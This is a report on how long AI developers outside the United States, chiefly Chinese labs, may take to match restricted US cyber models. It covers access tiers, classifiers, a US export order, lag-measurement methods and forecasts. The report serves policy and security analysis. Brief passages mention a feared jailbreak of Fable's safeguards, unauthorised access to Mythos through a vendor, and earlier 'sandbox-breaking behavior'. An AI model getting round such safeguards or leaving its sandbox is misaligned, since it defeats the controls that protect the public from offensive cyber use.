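# How long AI developers outside the United States will take to match restricted US cyber capabilities

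## The restricted US models and the developers pursuing them

AI models that write software can also find flaws in it, some of which let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced a model that it considered too good at this to sell to the public. OpenAI, another American company, restricted a cyber model of its own the same month. Both have since widened access considerably, but they still reserve the full cyber abilities of their strongest models for users they have vetted. Developers outside the United States, above all in China, are working on models of comparable strength, and several of them publish their models for anyone to download. Software makers and network operators have roughly until one of these models matches the restricted American ones to repair their systems.

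### Cyber skills and how testers measure them

Hacking involves several skills, and a model may be strong in one and weak in another. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software that an attacker could abuse. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developer does not yet know about. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack, such as one that lets the attacker run programs on the victim's computer. This is a separate skill because many flaws are hard or impossible to exploit. In an end-to-end attack, the attacker gets into a network, moves from one machine to the next, and ends with the data or control they wanted.

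Defenders need these skills too. They have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw needs urgent repair. For this reason, the American companies did not train their models to refuse all such work, and their access rules tend to be loosest for discovery and tightest for exploits.

Testers measure cyber capabilities in two ways. A narrow cyber task is a short test of one skill with an answer that a computer can check. It is usually a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, described one of its ranges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The range has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance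 to takeover of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

Ranges resemble real attacks more closely than narrow tasks do, but they still leave out a lot. AISI's range had no staff trying to stop the intruder and no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. It was still unclear whether the model could do the same to a well-defended network.

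### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026), together with a programme of that name for using the model defensively. Anthropic said that in the preceding weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting it.

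Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not build as a hacking tool. Anthropic attributed the model's cyber skills to its strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, a rival developer could match those skills without a special cyber programme, by building a model that is good enough at ordinary programming work. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, but gave no date.

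So Anthropic did not release the model generally. It gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic said it was withholding a general release because it lacked safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. The programme grew from about 50 members to about 200 early in June, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). When Anthropic announced the expansion, it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had strong enough safeguards.

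### One model in two versions, and the June order

Anthropic changed its position on the safeguards within days. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, saying that new guardrails made this safe (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). It also released Claude Mythos 5, which it described as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and offered it first to Glasswing members.

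"Mythos-class" describes how capable a model is. Under this arrangement, which has lasted, the public can buy a Mythos-class model, but the use of its cyber abilities remains restricted. The safeguards are mostly classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. In the November versions, Fable's classifiers block requests for penetration testing (authorised trial break-ins) and for writing exploits, and an older, weaker model answers instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Testing Fable on such tasks would therefore reveal little about what the underlying model can do.

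The first attempt to restrict these models by law came on 12 June, three days after Fable's release, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all its customers (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government did not publish the order, so most of what outsiders know about its grounds comes from Anthropic (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that keep Fable from certain cyber tasks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind, and added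 that Anthropic called the problem narrow and had received no detailed written case for the government's position. Anthropic also argued that the same standard, if applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new model releases (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*).

The Commerce Department terminated the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. That removed the bar on foreigners, but Anthropic's own limits stayed in place, so Mythos 5 remained available only to approved users. The episode lasted 18 days, but it probably mattered more abroad than its length suggests. It showed companies and governments outside the United States that they could lose an American model overnight, which gave them one reason to want a domestic model.

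Anthropic has since given many more users access. In April, it planned its Cyber Verification Program to help security professionals when safeguards on its other models obstructed their legitimate work. In October, in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it also opened the Mythos models to the programme's members. It divided the members into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members to the highest. Companies that buy access through Anthropic's API or enterprise plan can apply for any tier. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, according to Anthropic's help pages. Every tier includes the latest Mythos model, and the tier determines which safeguards Anthropic removes.

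### OpenAI's cyber models and Daybreak

OpenAI also restricts access to its cyber models, which are specialised versions of its general models. On 30 April it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reported. OpenAI had earlier mocked Anthropic's restrictions, according to a TechCrunch headline that the newsletter quoted. When OpenAI updated its next cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only about 30 partners could use it at first, the newsletter CyberMaterial reported.

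In August OpenAI split its access scheme, Daybreak, into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with lighter safeguards, for finding flaws, reviewing code and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red adds the specialised models, for people whose authorised work includes building exploits and staging attacks on their own or their clients' systems. Members must prove their identity, sign legal attestations and accept monitoring, and from September individual members also had to use hardware security keys.

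OpenAI compared its access tiers by sending its models requests for advanced offensive work and counting how often they complied. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model at the time, completed 95.0% of the requests. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access, so a Blue member who needs a working exploit is hardly better off than the public. The difference in ability between the two models may be smaller than these rates suggest, because the test measured willingness to comply, which OpenAI can raise or lower in training.

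OpenAI grades its models under its own Preparedness Framework, and until August none had passed the "High" level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two cases in which the next level, "Critical", can apply. In one, the model finds zero-days of all levels of severity and builds working exploits for them in many well-protected real systems without human help. In the other, it devises and carries out new end-to-end attacks on such targets, given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, its next general model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and strengthened the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A rival that stole the weights would have Astra's capabilities without having to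 develop a comparable model.

In September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and released GPT-6 Astra, but did not give everyone access to all of its cyber abilities, as Campus Technology reported in *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 5 November it introduced a specialised successor, GPT-6 Cyber. In one of OpenAI's tests, on remote exploits, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber is also rated Critical, and OpenAI opened it to selected Red customers and promised it to the rest within weeks, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

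At the end of November 2026 access to the main models stood as follows.

| Model | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public, with classifiers that block most offensive cyber work |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Members of the Cyber Verification Program; enterprise customers outside it, through a code-scanning product |
| GPT-6 Astra | The public, with limits on cyber work; Daybreak Blue members, with lighter limits |
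| GPT-5.6-Cyber | All Daybreak Red customers |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers at launch, with the rest to follow |

The most recent change came on 30 November, when Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to approved American public-sector teams through AWS GovCloud (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). US citizens operate this section of Amazon's cloud, which can handle work under American arms-export rules. Anthropic no longer lists Mythos Preview for any of its tiers. A forecast of when somebody will "match Mythos" therefore has to specify the model, because a rival could match Mythos Preview as it stood in April while falling further behind the best current American model.

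Some organizations outside the United States also have access to the restricted models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cyber agency and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models. How long developers outside the United States take to catch up matters to these countries mostly as it does to American defenders, because their own defenders already have the tools, at least for as long as Washington and the companies allow it.

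### The developers in pursuit

China has the largest group of companies trying to reach this level. Z.ai, which was called Zhipu until 2025, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is an offshoot of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with a reasoning model that came close to the American ones of the time. Moonshot AI, another Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Tencent, which owns WeChat and makes the Hunyuan models, are large internet companies with their own cloud businesses. The sixth company, 360, sells antivirus and other security software, and its researchers have won international hacking contests. It has long experience with software flaws but much less with training large models.

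Most of these companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and modify. Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models are all closed, meaning that they run only on the developer's service and customers send them requests over the internet. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot have built their reputations on open-weight models. Alibaba and Tencent have published many as well, though Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed.

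The controls described above all depend on the developer running the model. Anthropic can screen requests to Fable with a classifier, check who is using it, monitor what they do, and withdraw the model from everyone in a day, as it did in June. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse harmful requests before release, but a user with modest skill can train the refusals out, and nobody can recall the copies. US restrictions would do very little to limit access to any capability that an open-weight model also had.

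"Matching" can mean either that a Chinese company builds a closed model as capable as Mythos or that it publishes the weights of such a model. In the first case, the United States loses its exclusive hold on the capability, and the Chinese state may gain from it, but criminals elsewhere do not get the model. In the second, anyone can get it, including those criminals. The time between the two events depends on what Chinese firms and authorities decide to release as well as on what they can build.

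### What the interval is for

OpenAI called the time before attackers have such models a narrowing window for defenders, and Anthropic set up Glasswing on the same reasoning. Anthropic says some of the organisations in its limited programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure comes from participants through Anthropic, which sells the model, and it includes flaws of every severity, so it is a poor measure of how much security has improved.

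After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm it, write a fix and test it, and then everyone who runs the software has to install the fix. For example, ETV Bharat reported that GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the system on which most servers run, and that OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches while work on other fixes continued. The models have made finding flaws much easier. Installing the fixes still depends on how quickly hospitals, factories and town councils can act, and many of them run old software that they cannot easily replace.

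Publishing a fix creates a danger because attackers can learn from it where the flaw was. Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios. Before such models existed, organisations that were slow to install fixes could sometimes count on the scarcity of people able to write exploits. Once an open-weight model can do this work, that protection is gone, and a rival can cause trouble by exploiting old flaws quickly, even if it can't discover new ones.

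There is some evidence that scanning software early has lasting security benefits. Help Net Security's report on the release of Mythos 5.2 quoted Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox maker Mozilla, as saying that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. If so, an attacker who obtains the equivalent of Mythos Preview will be attacking a version of Firefox that stronger models have already searched. But Grinstead also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results, so there were still bugs to find, and few other software projects have had a year of such close attention.

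The restrictions can also keep defenders from making full use of the time before other developers catch up. Some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on TechCrunch. The complaint grows stronger as open-weight models improve, because once one of them can do something Daybreak Blue prohibits, the limit restricts only defenders. OpenAI has tried to reach the defenders least able to help themselves with $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support, announced in September in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

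Nobody has said how much time defenders would need to repair their systems before an open-weight model matches the restricted US models. Anthropic wrote in April that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years and that AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. If both are true, the repairs will be unfinished when such a model appears, and a few extra months would mostly affect which systems have been repaired by then.

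## How a lag in months is measured and turned into a forecast date

Most forecasts of when a rival will match Mythos Preview project a past delay forward. Testers take a new model from outside the United States, find the earlier American model that did about as well on the same tests, and count the months between the two release dates. Forecasters then add this lag to the release date of Mythos Preview. Their forecasts differ mainly because they choose different tests, models and dates, which can move the answer by half a year.

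### Matching scores and subtracting dates

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as gap = D − T, where D is the rival model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same or a higher score.

The best-documented cyber case is GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026 and AISI evaluated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). AISI gave the model 70 narrow tasks, from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that usually take ten years' experience. It allowed five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2's average success rate was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, both overall and at each of the four difficulty levels. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 131 days, or about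 4.3 months, before GLM-5.2.

AISI also ran GLM-5.2 ten times on the 32-step network range that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish. This time it compared the average number of steps completed, and GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released on 24 November 2025, 204 days (about 6.7 months) before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

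AISI trusts the lag measured on narrow tasks more than the one measured on ranges, because it has many narrow tasks and only a few ranges. A model may also stall on a range because it plans badly over a long job, even though it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best performance from the open models, so both measured lags may be slightly too long.

New models arrive weeks or months apart, so a rival's score usually falls between those of two American models. Matching it to the older, weaker model overstates the lag, and matching it to the newer, stronger one understates it (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). AISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, comparable to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, which makes the lag 5.0 months. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), the newsletter of an Anthropic co-founder,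 placed the same result somewhere between Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. Matching it to GPT-5 would make the lag 8.5 months.

scaling01 prefers to draw a trend line through each country's best scores and measure the distance between the lines. This removes the accidents of release timing, but the result depends on the shape of the line, and a smooth line hides any sudden break. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, on a general capability index, the neighbouring American models gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months and the trend lines gave 6.1.

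Scores are also noisy, so the measured lag depends on how close two models must be to count as level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, resamples its benchmark data many times and refits its general index on each sample. It counts an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. By that rule, the best open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the lag becomes six months. Epoch also measured a gap of eight index points. That is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart, so the same scores can also give a lag of eight and a half months.

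### From a lag to a date

The forecast date for a match is the target's release date plus the lag. Mythos Preview was released on 7 April 2026, so a lag of 131 days gives 16 August and a lag of 204 days gives 28 October. Both dates have passed. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but still well below the leading American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

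The ten-week gap between the two dates comes from two tests on a single model and is not a margin of error. It leaves out the uncertainty in each match and the chance that the next lag will differ from the last. AISI's range for 2025, 6 to 10 months, would have put the match between 7 October 2026 and 7 February 2027. AISI gave no date for matching Mythos Preview and warned that its finding did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by that model and GPT-5.5.

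### Four questions inside one number

Forecasters who quote a lag are often answering different questions, partly because some mean the lag behind a fixed target and others the lag behind the moving frontier. Mythos Preview is a fixed target, and if Chinese models keep improving, one of them will match it on some particular day. The moving frontier is whichever American model is best at the time, and a rival can stay the same number of months behind it indefinitely. yaroslavvb gives the example of GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind the closed model with an equal score on a general index. Claude Fable 5 was already nine points higher on that index.

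The fixed target matters to a hospital that wants to know when criminals could do what Mythos Preview did in April, while the moving frontier matters to a government comparing its capabilities with China's.

Even when the target is a single model, its measured capability can change a little. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview after its first tests. The newer checkpoint finished the 32-step range in six of ten attempts, up from three for the first, and completed a second range that no model had solved before. A rival could match the first checkpoint's April results and still fall short of the newer one's.

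Forecasters also differ on whether they count only open-weight models or any model from outside the United States. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months applies to open-weight models, so it would not change if a Chinese company had a better model that it kept closed. The open-weight lag is therefore an upper limit on China's true lag as long as the leading open model is Chinese, which for now it usually is. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares scores on 17 general benchmarks, gets much the same results from Chinese open models alone as from all open models, back to July 2024.

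The forecast dates also depend on the starting date. scaling01, citing the technical document that Anthropic published with the model, reports that Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, though possibly in another version. Counting the same two lags from that day moves the forecast dates 42 days earlier, to 5 July and 16 September.

That calculation, however, adds a lag measured between releases to an internal date. The 131 and 204 days run from one release to another, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 must also have existed inside Anthropic before customers got them. If the forecaster counts from internal dates for those models too, the lag grows, and the predicted date of the rival's release hardly moves, except to the extent that Mythos Preview waited longer than usual. If Anthropic normally kept a model in-house for three weeks, for example, the forecast would move earlier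 by the remaining three weeks of Mythos Preview's wait, to 26 July and 7 October. Outsiders do not know the usual wait, so scaling01 counted from 7 April.

The count could also start later, on 9 June, when Fable 5 became the first Mythos-class model available to the public. Opus 4.5 and 4.6, by contrast, went on general sale when Anthropic released them. Counting from 9 June gives forecast dates of 18 October and 30 December. The later start is better if rivals catch up partly by training on the outputs of American models, since they had little chance to query Mythos Preview. The date of public access matters much less if they catch up mainly through their own research.

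Finally, a lag may cover one skill or many. CAISI's method combines results across many skills and can compare models tested on different tasks. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and takes the probability that the model solves the task to be 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, with equal weight for each of five domains, including cyber. By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to CAISI (2026). It was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, and five months behind on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. On AISI's main cyber range, it did worse than an American model seven months older.

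An overall score covers many tasks, so a few lucky results have little effect on it. But a model can be better or worse at hacking than its overall score suggests, so a lag measured on cyber tests is more relevant to forecasts about Mythos Preview's cyber skills, even when there are fewer tests. With very few tests, the estimate becomes unreliable. UK AISI and CAISI had to place Kimi K3 on their cyber scale using one benchmark of 41 exploit tasks, and they reported its shortfall in scores and completed steps, not in months.

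### What a month of lag is worth

A six-month lag may matter a little or a lot, depending on how fast the frontier is moving. AISI tracks that speed using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. For example, it calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

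AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date to estimate how long the horizon takes to double. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the doubling time at roughly eight months and described this as an upper bound. By February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. Dropping any one model from the fit gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The research firm Lyptus tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This gives the faster rate some independent support, although Lyptus used a 50% success rate and AISI's 4.7 months is for 80%. In late November, AISI's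 blog listed no newer AISI estimate.

With a doubling time, one can convert a lag into a difference in capability. A rival that lags by L months has the horizon that the frontier had L months ago. If the frontier's horizon doubles every D months, it is now 2^(L/D) times as long as the rival's. For a lag of six months, the ratio is about 2.4 with a doubling time of 4.7 months and about 1.7 with the earlier estimate of eight months.

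The table applies this to AISI's lags, with the date that each implies for Mythos Preview.

| Lag in months | Basis | Match, counted from 7 April 2026 | Ratio if D = 4.7 | Ratio if D = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | GLM-5.2, narrow tasks | 16 August 2026 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 6.0 | Open models of 2025, low end | 7 October 2026 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 6.7 | GLM-5.2, cyber range | 28 October 2026 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
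| 10.0 | Open models of 2025, high end | 7 February 2027 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

The ratios compare only the length of tasks that models can reliably do. If a rival can reliably do 16-minute tasks, a ratio of 2.4 means that the frontier model can reliably do tasks of about 39 minutes, not that it can do 2.4 times as much damage. Going from 16 to 39 minutes might add little, or it might be just enough to finish an exploit that the weaker model always abandons halfway. AISI adds that its horizons do not measure how well these skills work against defended systems.

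Doubling times also depend on how the tester runs the models. AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task keeps old and new models comparable, but it understates what the newest models can do, because they gain most from larger budgets. AISI found in a mid-2026 study that raising such caps changes how fast the frontier appears to move. The ratio for a given lag then changes too.

The lag in months can shrink even as Chinese developers fall further behind in capability, if the doubling time also shortens. The midpoints of AISI's two ranges for the lag are eight months for 2025 and 5.5 months for mid-2026. If the doubling time was eight months in the earlier period and 4.7 in the later one, the capability ratio rose from 2.0 to about 2.3, so Chinese developers fell slightly further behind. If 4.7 months is the better estimate for both periods, the ratio fell from about 3.3 to 2.3, so they narrowed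 the gap. AISI's 4.7-month figure covers most of 2025 too, which favours the second reading, but AISI also says that the doubling has become faster over time.

### What a constant lag assumes

A forecaster who adds last year's lag to the date of this year's American model assumes that both sides improve at the same rate. If the rival's doubling time is longer, the lag grows. With an American doubling time of 4.7 months and a Chinese one of six, Chinese developers need a month to make the progress that American developers made in 0.78 of a month. The lag then grows by about 2.6 months a year, and a forecast that ignores this will be too early.

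A sudden jump throws the forecast off more, and immediately. If an American model has a horizon J times as long as the trend predicted, a rival improving at the usual pace needs an extra D × log₂ J months to match it, on top of the usual lag. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, one additional doubling (J = 2) moves the match with Mythos Preview from 16 August 2026 to 6 January 2027, or from 28 October 2026 to 20 March 2027. Two additional doublings would add 9.4 months.

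Mythos Preview seems to have been such a jump, and so does GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April. Both were well above both of AISI's trends, but AISI could not say how far above because it did not have enough long tasks. Only six of its narrow tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. J is therefore unknown for Mythos Preview, the model that most forecasts are about, and the two-doubling case above can't be ruled out.

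A general index, for which scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score, shows how the two lags can differ. The backward-looking lag, the age of the American performance that Kimi K3 had reached in July, was about five or six months. The forward-looking lag, the time from Mythos Preview's release until Chinese models reach its score, was eleven months. scaling01's central date was 7 March 2027, with a range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. Roughly half of the eleven months is the usual gap between the trend lines, and most of the rest is because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the American trend. The index does not measure cyber skills separately, so these dates should not be applied to them, but a forecaster using cyber scores would face the same difference between the lags.

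There is still a case for assuming a constant lag. Chinese progress also comes in steps, and whatever produced the American jump, perhaps larger models or better training on long tasks, may be available to others within the usual few months. The lag AISI measured narrowed while American cyber capabilities were already rising quickly. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 mark the start of a faster trend that rivals can join, the old lag could still be about right. AISI thought it too early to tell, and its measurement of GLM-5.2 doesn't help answer the question because it only covers capabilities that the American companies had reached by February.

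The way researchers measure lags makes a long one hard to notice while it is happening. *How far behind are open models* measures the time between a closed model passing a score threshold and an open model passing the same threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. Gaps that are still open are deliberately left out of the average so that the present can be compared fairly with earlier years. As a result, the gap Mythos Preview opened in April cannot raise the measured lag until an open model closes it.

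## Three views of how long matching will take

Forecasters start from roughly the same measured lag but reach different conclusions about when others will match the restricted American models. One group adds the lag to the American release date and expects a Chinese equivalent within about a year. Another thinks attackers can already do most of what they want with the models they have, so the date of a formal match hardly matters. A smaller group thinks Chinese developers are further behind than headlines suggest and may fall back more. Few forecasters show a calculation. Most gave their views in interviews, opinion articles or social media posts, and journalists altered several of the forecasts when reporting them.

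### A match six to twelve months after the American model

Logan Graham made the earliest forecast on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Graham heads Anthropic's frontier red team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. He expected other AI companies to release similarly powerful models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Axios paraphrased that range and quoted Graham as saying only that these capabilities "may come soon".

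His range covered every other AI company, including OpenAI. The same article reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small group of customers. By the end of April, AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Mythos Preview, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) questioned whether defenders would get the head start they had expected. OpenAI's progress is weak evidence about China, because OpenAI must have begun work on its model long before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

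Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 5 May that banks and other organisations had six to 12 months to fix their software before Chinese models equalled Mythos, according to a paraphrase in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. That puts the match between 5 November 2026 and 5 May 2027. The it-daily article *AI vulnerability scanning* attributes the same estimate to him for both open-source models and Chinese developers, and adds that researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, share his view.

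On 2 June Anthropic again gave a range of six to 12 months, this time for when it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. Counted from June, that window runs from December 2026 to June 2027, so the earliest date in Anthropic's forecasts had moved from October to December since April. This was not exactly a postponement, because the two statements described different events and many companies should take longer than one. But a reader who sees "Anthropic's six months" in a news story cannot tell which forecast it refers to. In September, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Amodei also gave six to 12 months for how soon a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless researchers slowed down, a forecast unrelated to China's lag.

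The case for a steady lag is that a Chinese company could match Mythos Preview just by continuing its present work. Its cyber skills came from the general improvements that every other lab is pursuing, not from special cyber training, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* pointed out when Anthropic announced the model. Just Security noted that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched leading American models within months, partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's restrictions would then delay a match but not prevent it. Just Security added that at least one group had already got into Mythos without permission, through one of Anthropic's vendors.

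Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in the Financial Times in late April that China's best models were about seven months behind the leading American ones, "potentially slightly more". His article, *China’s own Mythos is coming*, concluded that the United States had seven months to harden its digital infrastructure. Counted from the release of Mythos Preview, that period ended on 7 November 2026. McGuire gave no source for the figure, which describes AI models in general, so he was assuming that cyber capabilities spread at the same rate as other AI capabilities. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also used a seven-month figure for models in general.

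The best-known Chinese forecast came from Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, in an exchange on X in June. Elon Musk, the founder of the American AI company xAI, had answered a post about when China might produce a rival to Claude Fable 5 by writing "Probably Q1". Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have* (2026). In the South China Morning Post's *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic’s Fable 5?*, Xinmei Shen took Tang to mean before the end of 2026. Tang named no date, but the inference is fair because the first quarter begins on 1 January. In July ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reported that Tang had promised a Chinese model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year.

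Neither reply mentioned Mythos or hacking. Z.ai was then getting attention for coding, and its GLM-5.2 had just come second to Fable 5 in a ranking for front-end work, the part of a website or app that users see. Z.ai could match Fable 5 at that work and still fall short of the same underlying model at writing exploits. Musk's quarter runs from 6.8 to 9.7 months after Fable 5's release, or 8.8 to 11.8 months after Mythos Preview, so he agrees with Amodei on the interval from either starting point.

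Some forecasters gave a lag without naming a model. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same month, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months rather than years away, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours measured a lag of six and a half months across dozens of general tests, and concluded that people should expect whatever worries them about the strongest American AI to come from China about six months later. On that estimate, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive around 22 October 2026.

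Platformer reported a narrower forecast by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, that open-weight models would take about six months to catch up at finding bugs. The table compares his forecast with the others that imply a date.

| Forecaster | Made in | What a rival must match | Whose model counts | Forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Any other AI company | 6 to 18 months | October 2026 to October 2027 |
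| Alex Stamos | April 2026 | Leading models, at finding bugs | Open-weight models | About 6 months | October 2026 |
| Chris McGuire | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Chinese models | About 7 months | November 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | May 2026 | Mythos Preview | Chinese models | 6 to 12 months | November 2026 to May 2027 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Mythos-class models | Many other AI companies | 6 to 12 months | December 2026 to June 2027 |
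| Elon Musk | June 2026 | Fable 5 | Chinese models | "Probably Q1" | January to March 2027 |
| Tang Jie | June 2026 | Fable 5 | Chinese models | Sooner than Musk thought | By the end of 2026, as most readers took it |

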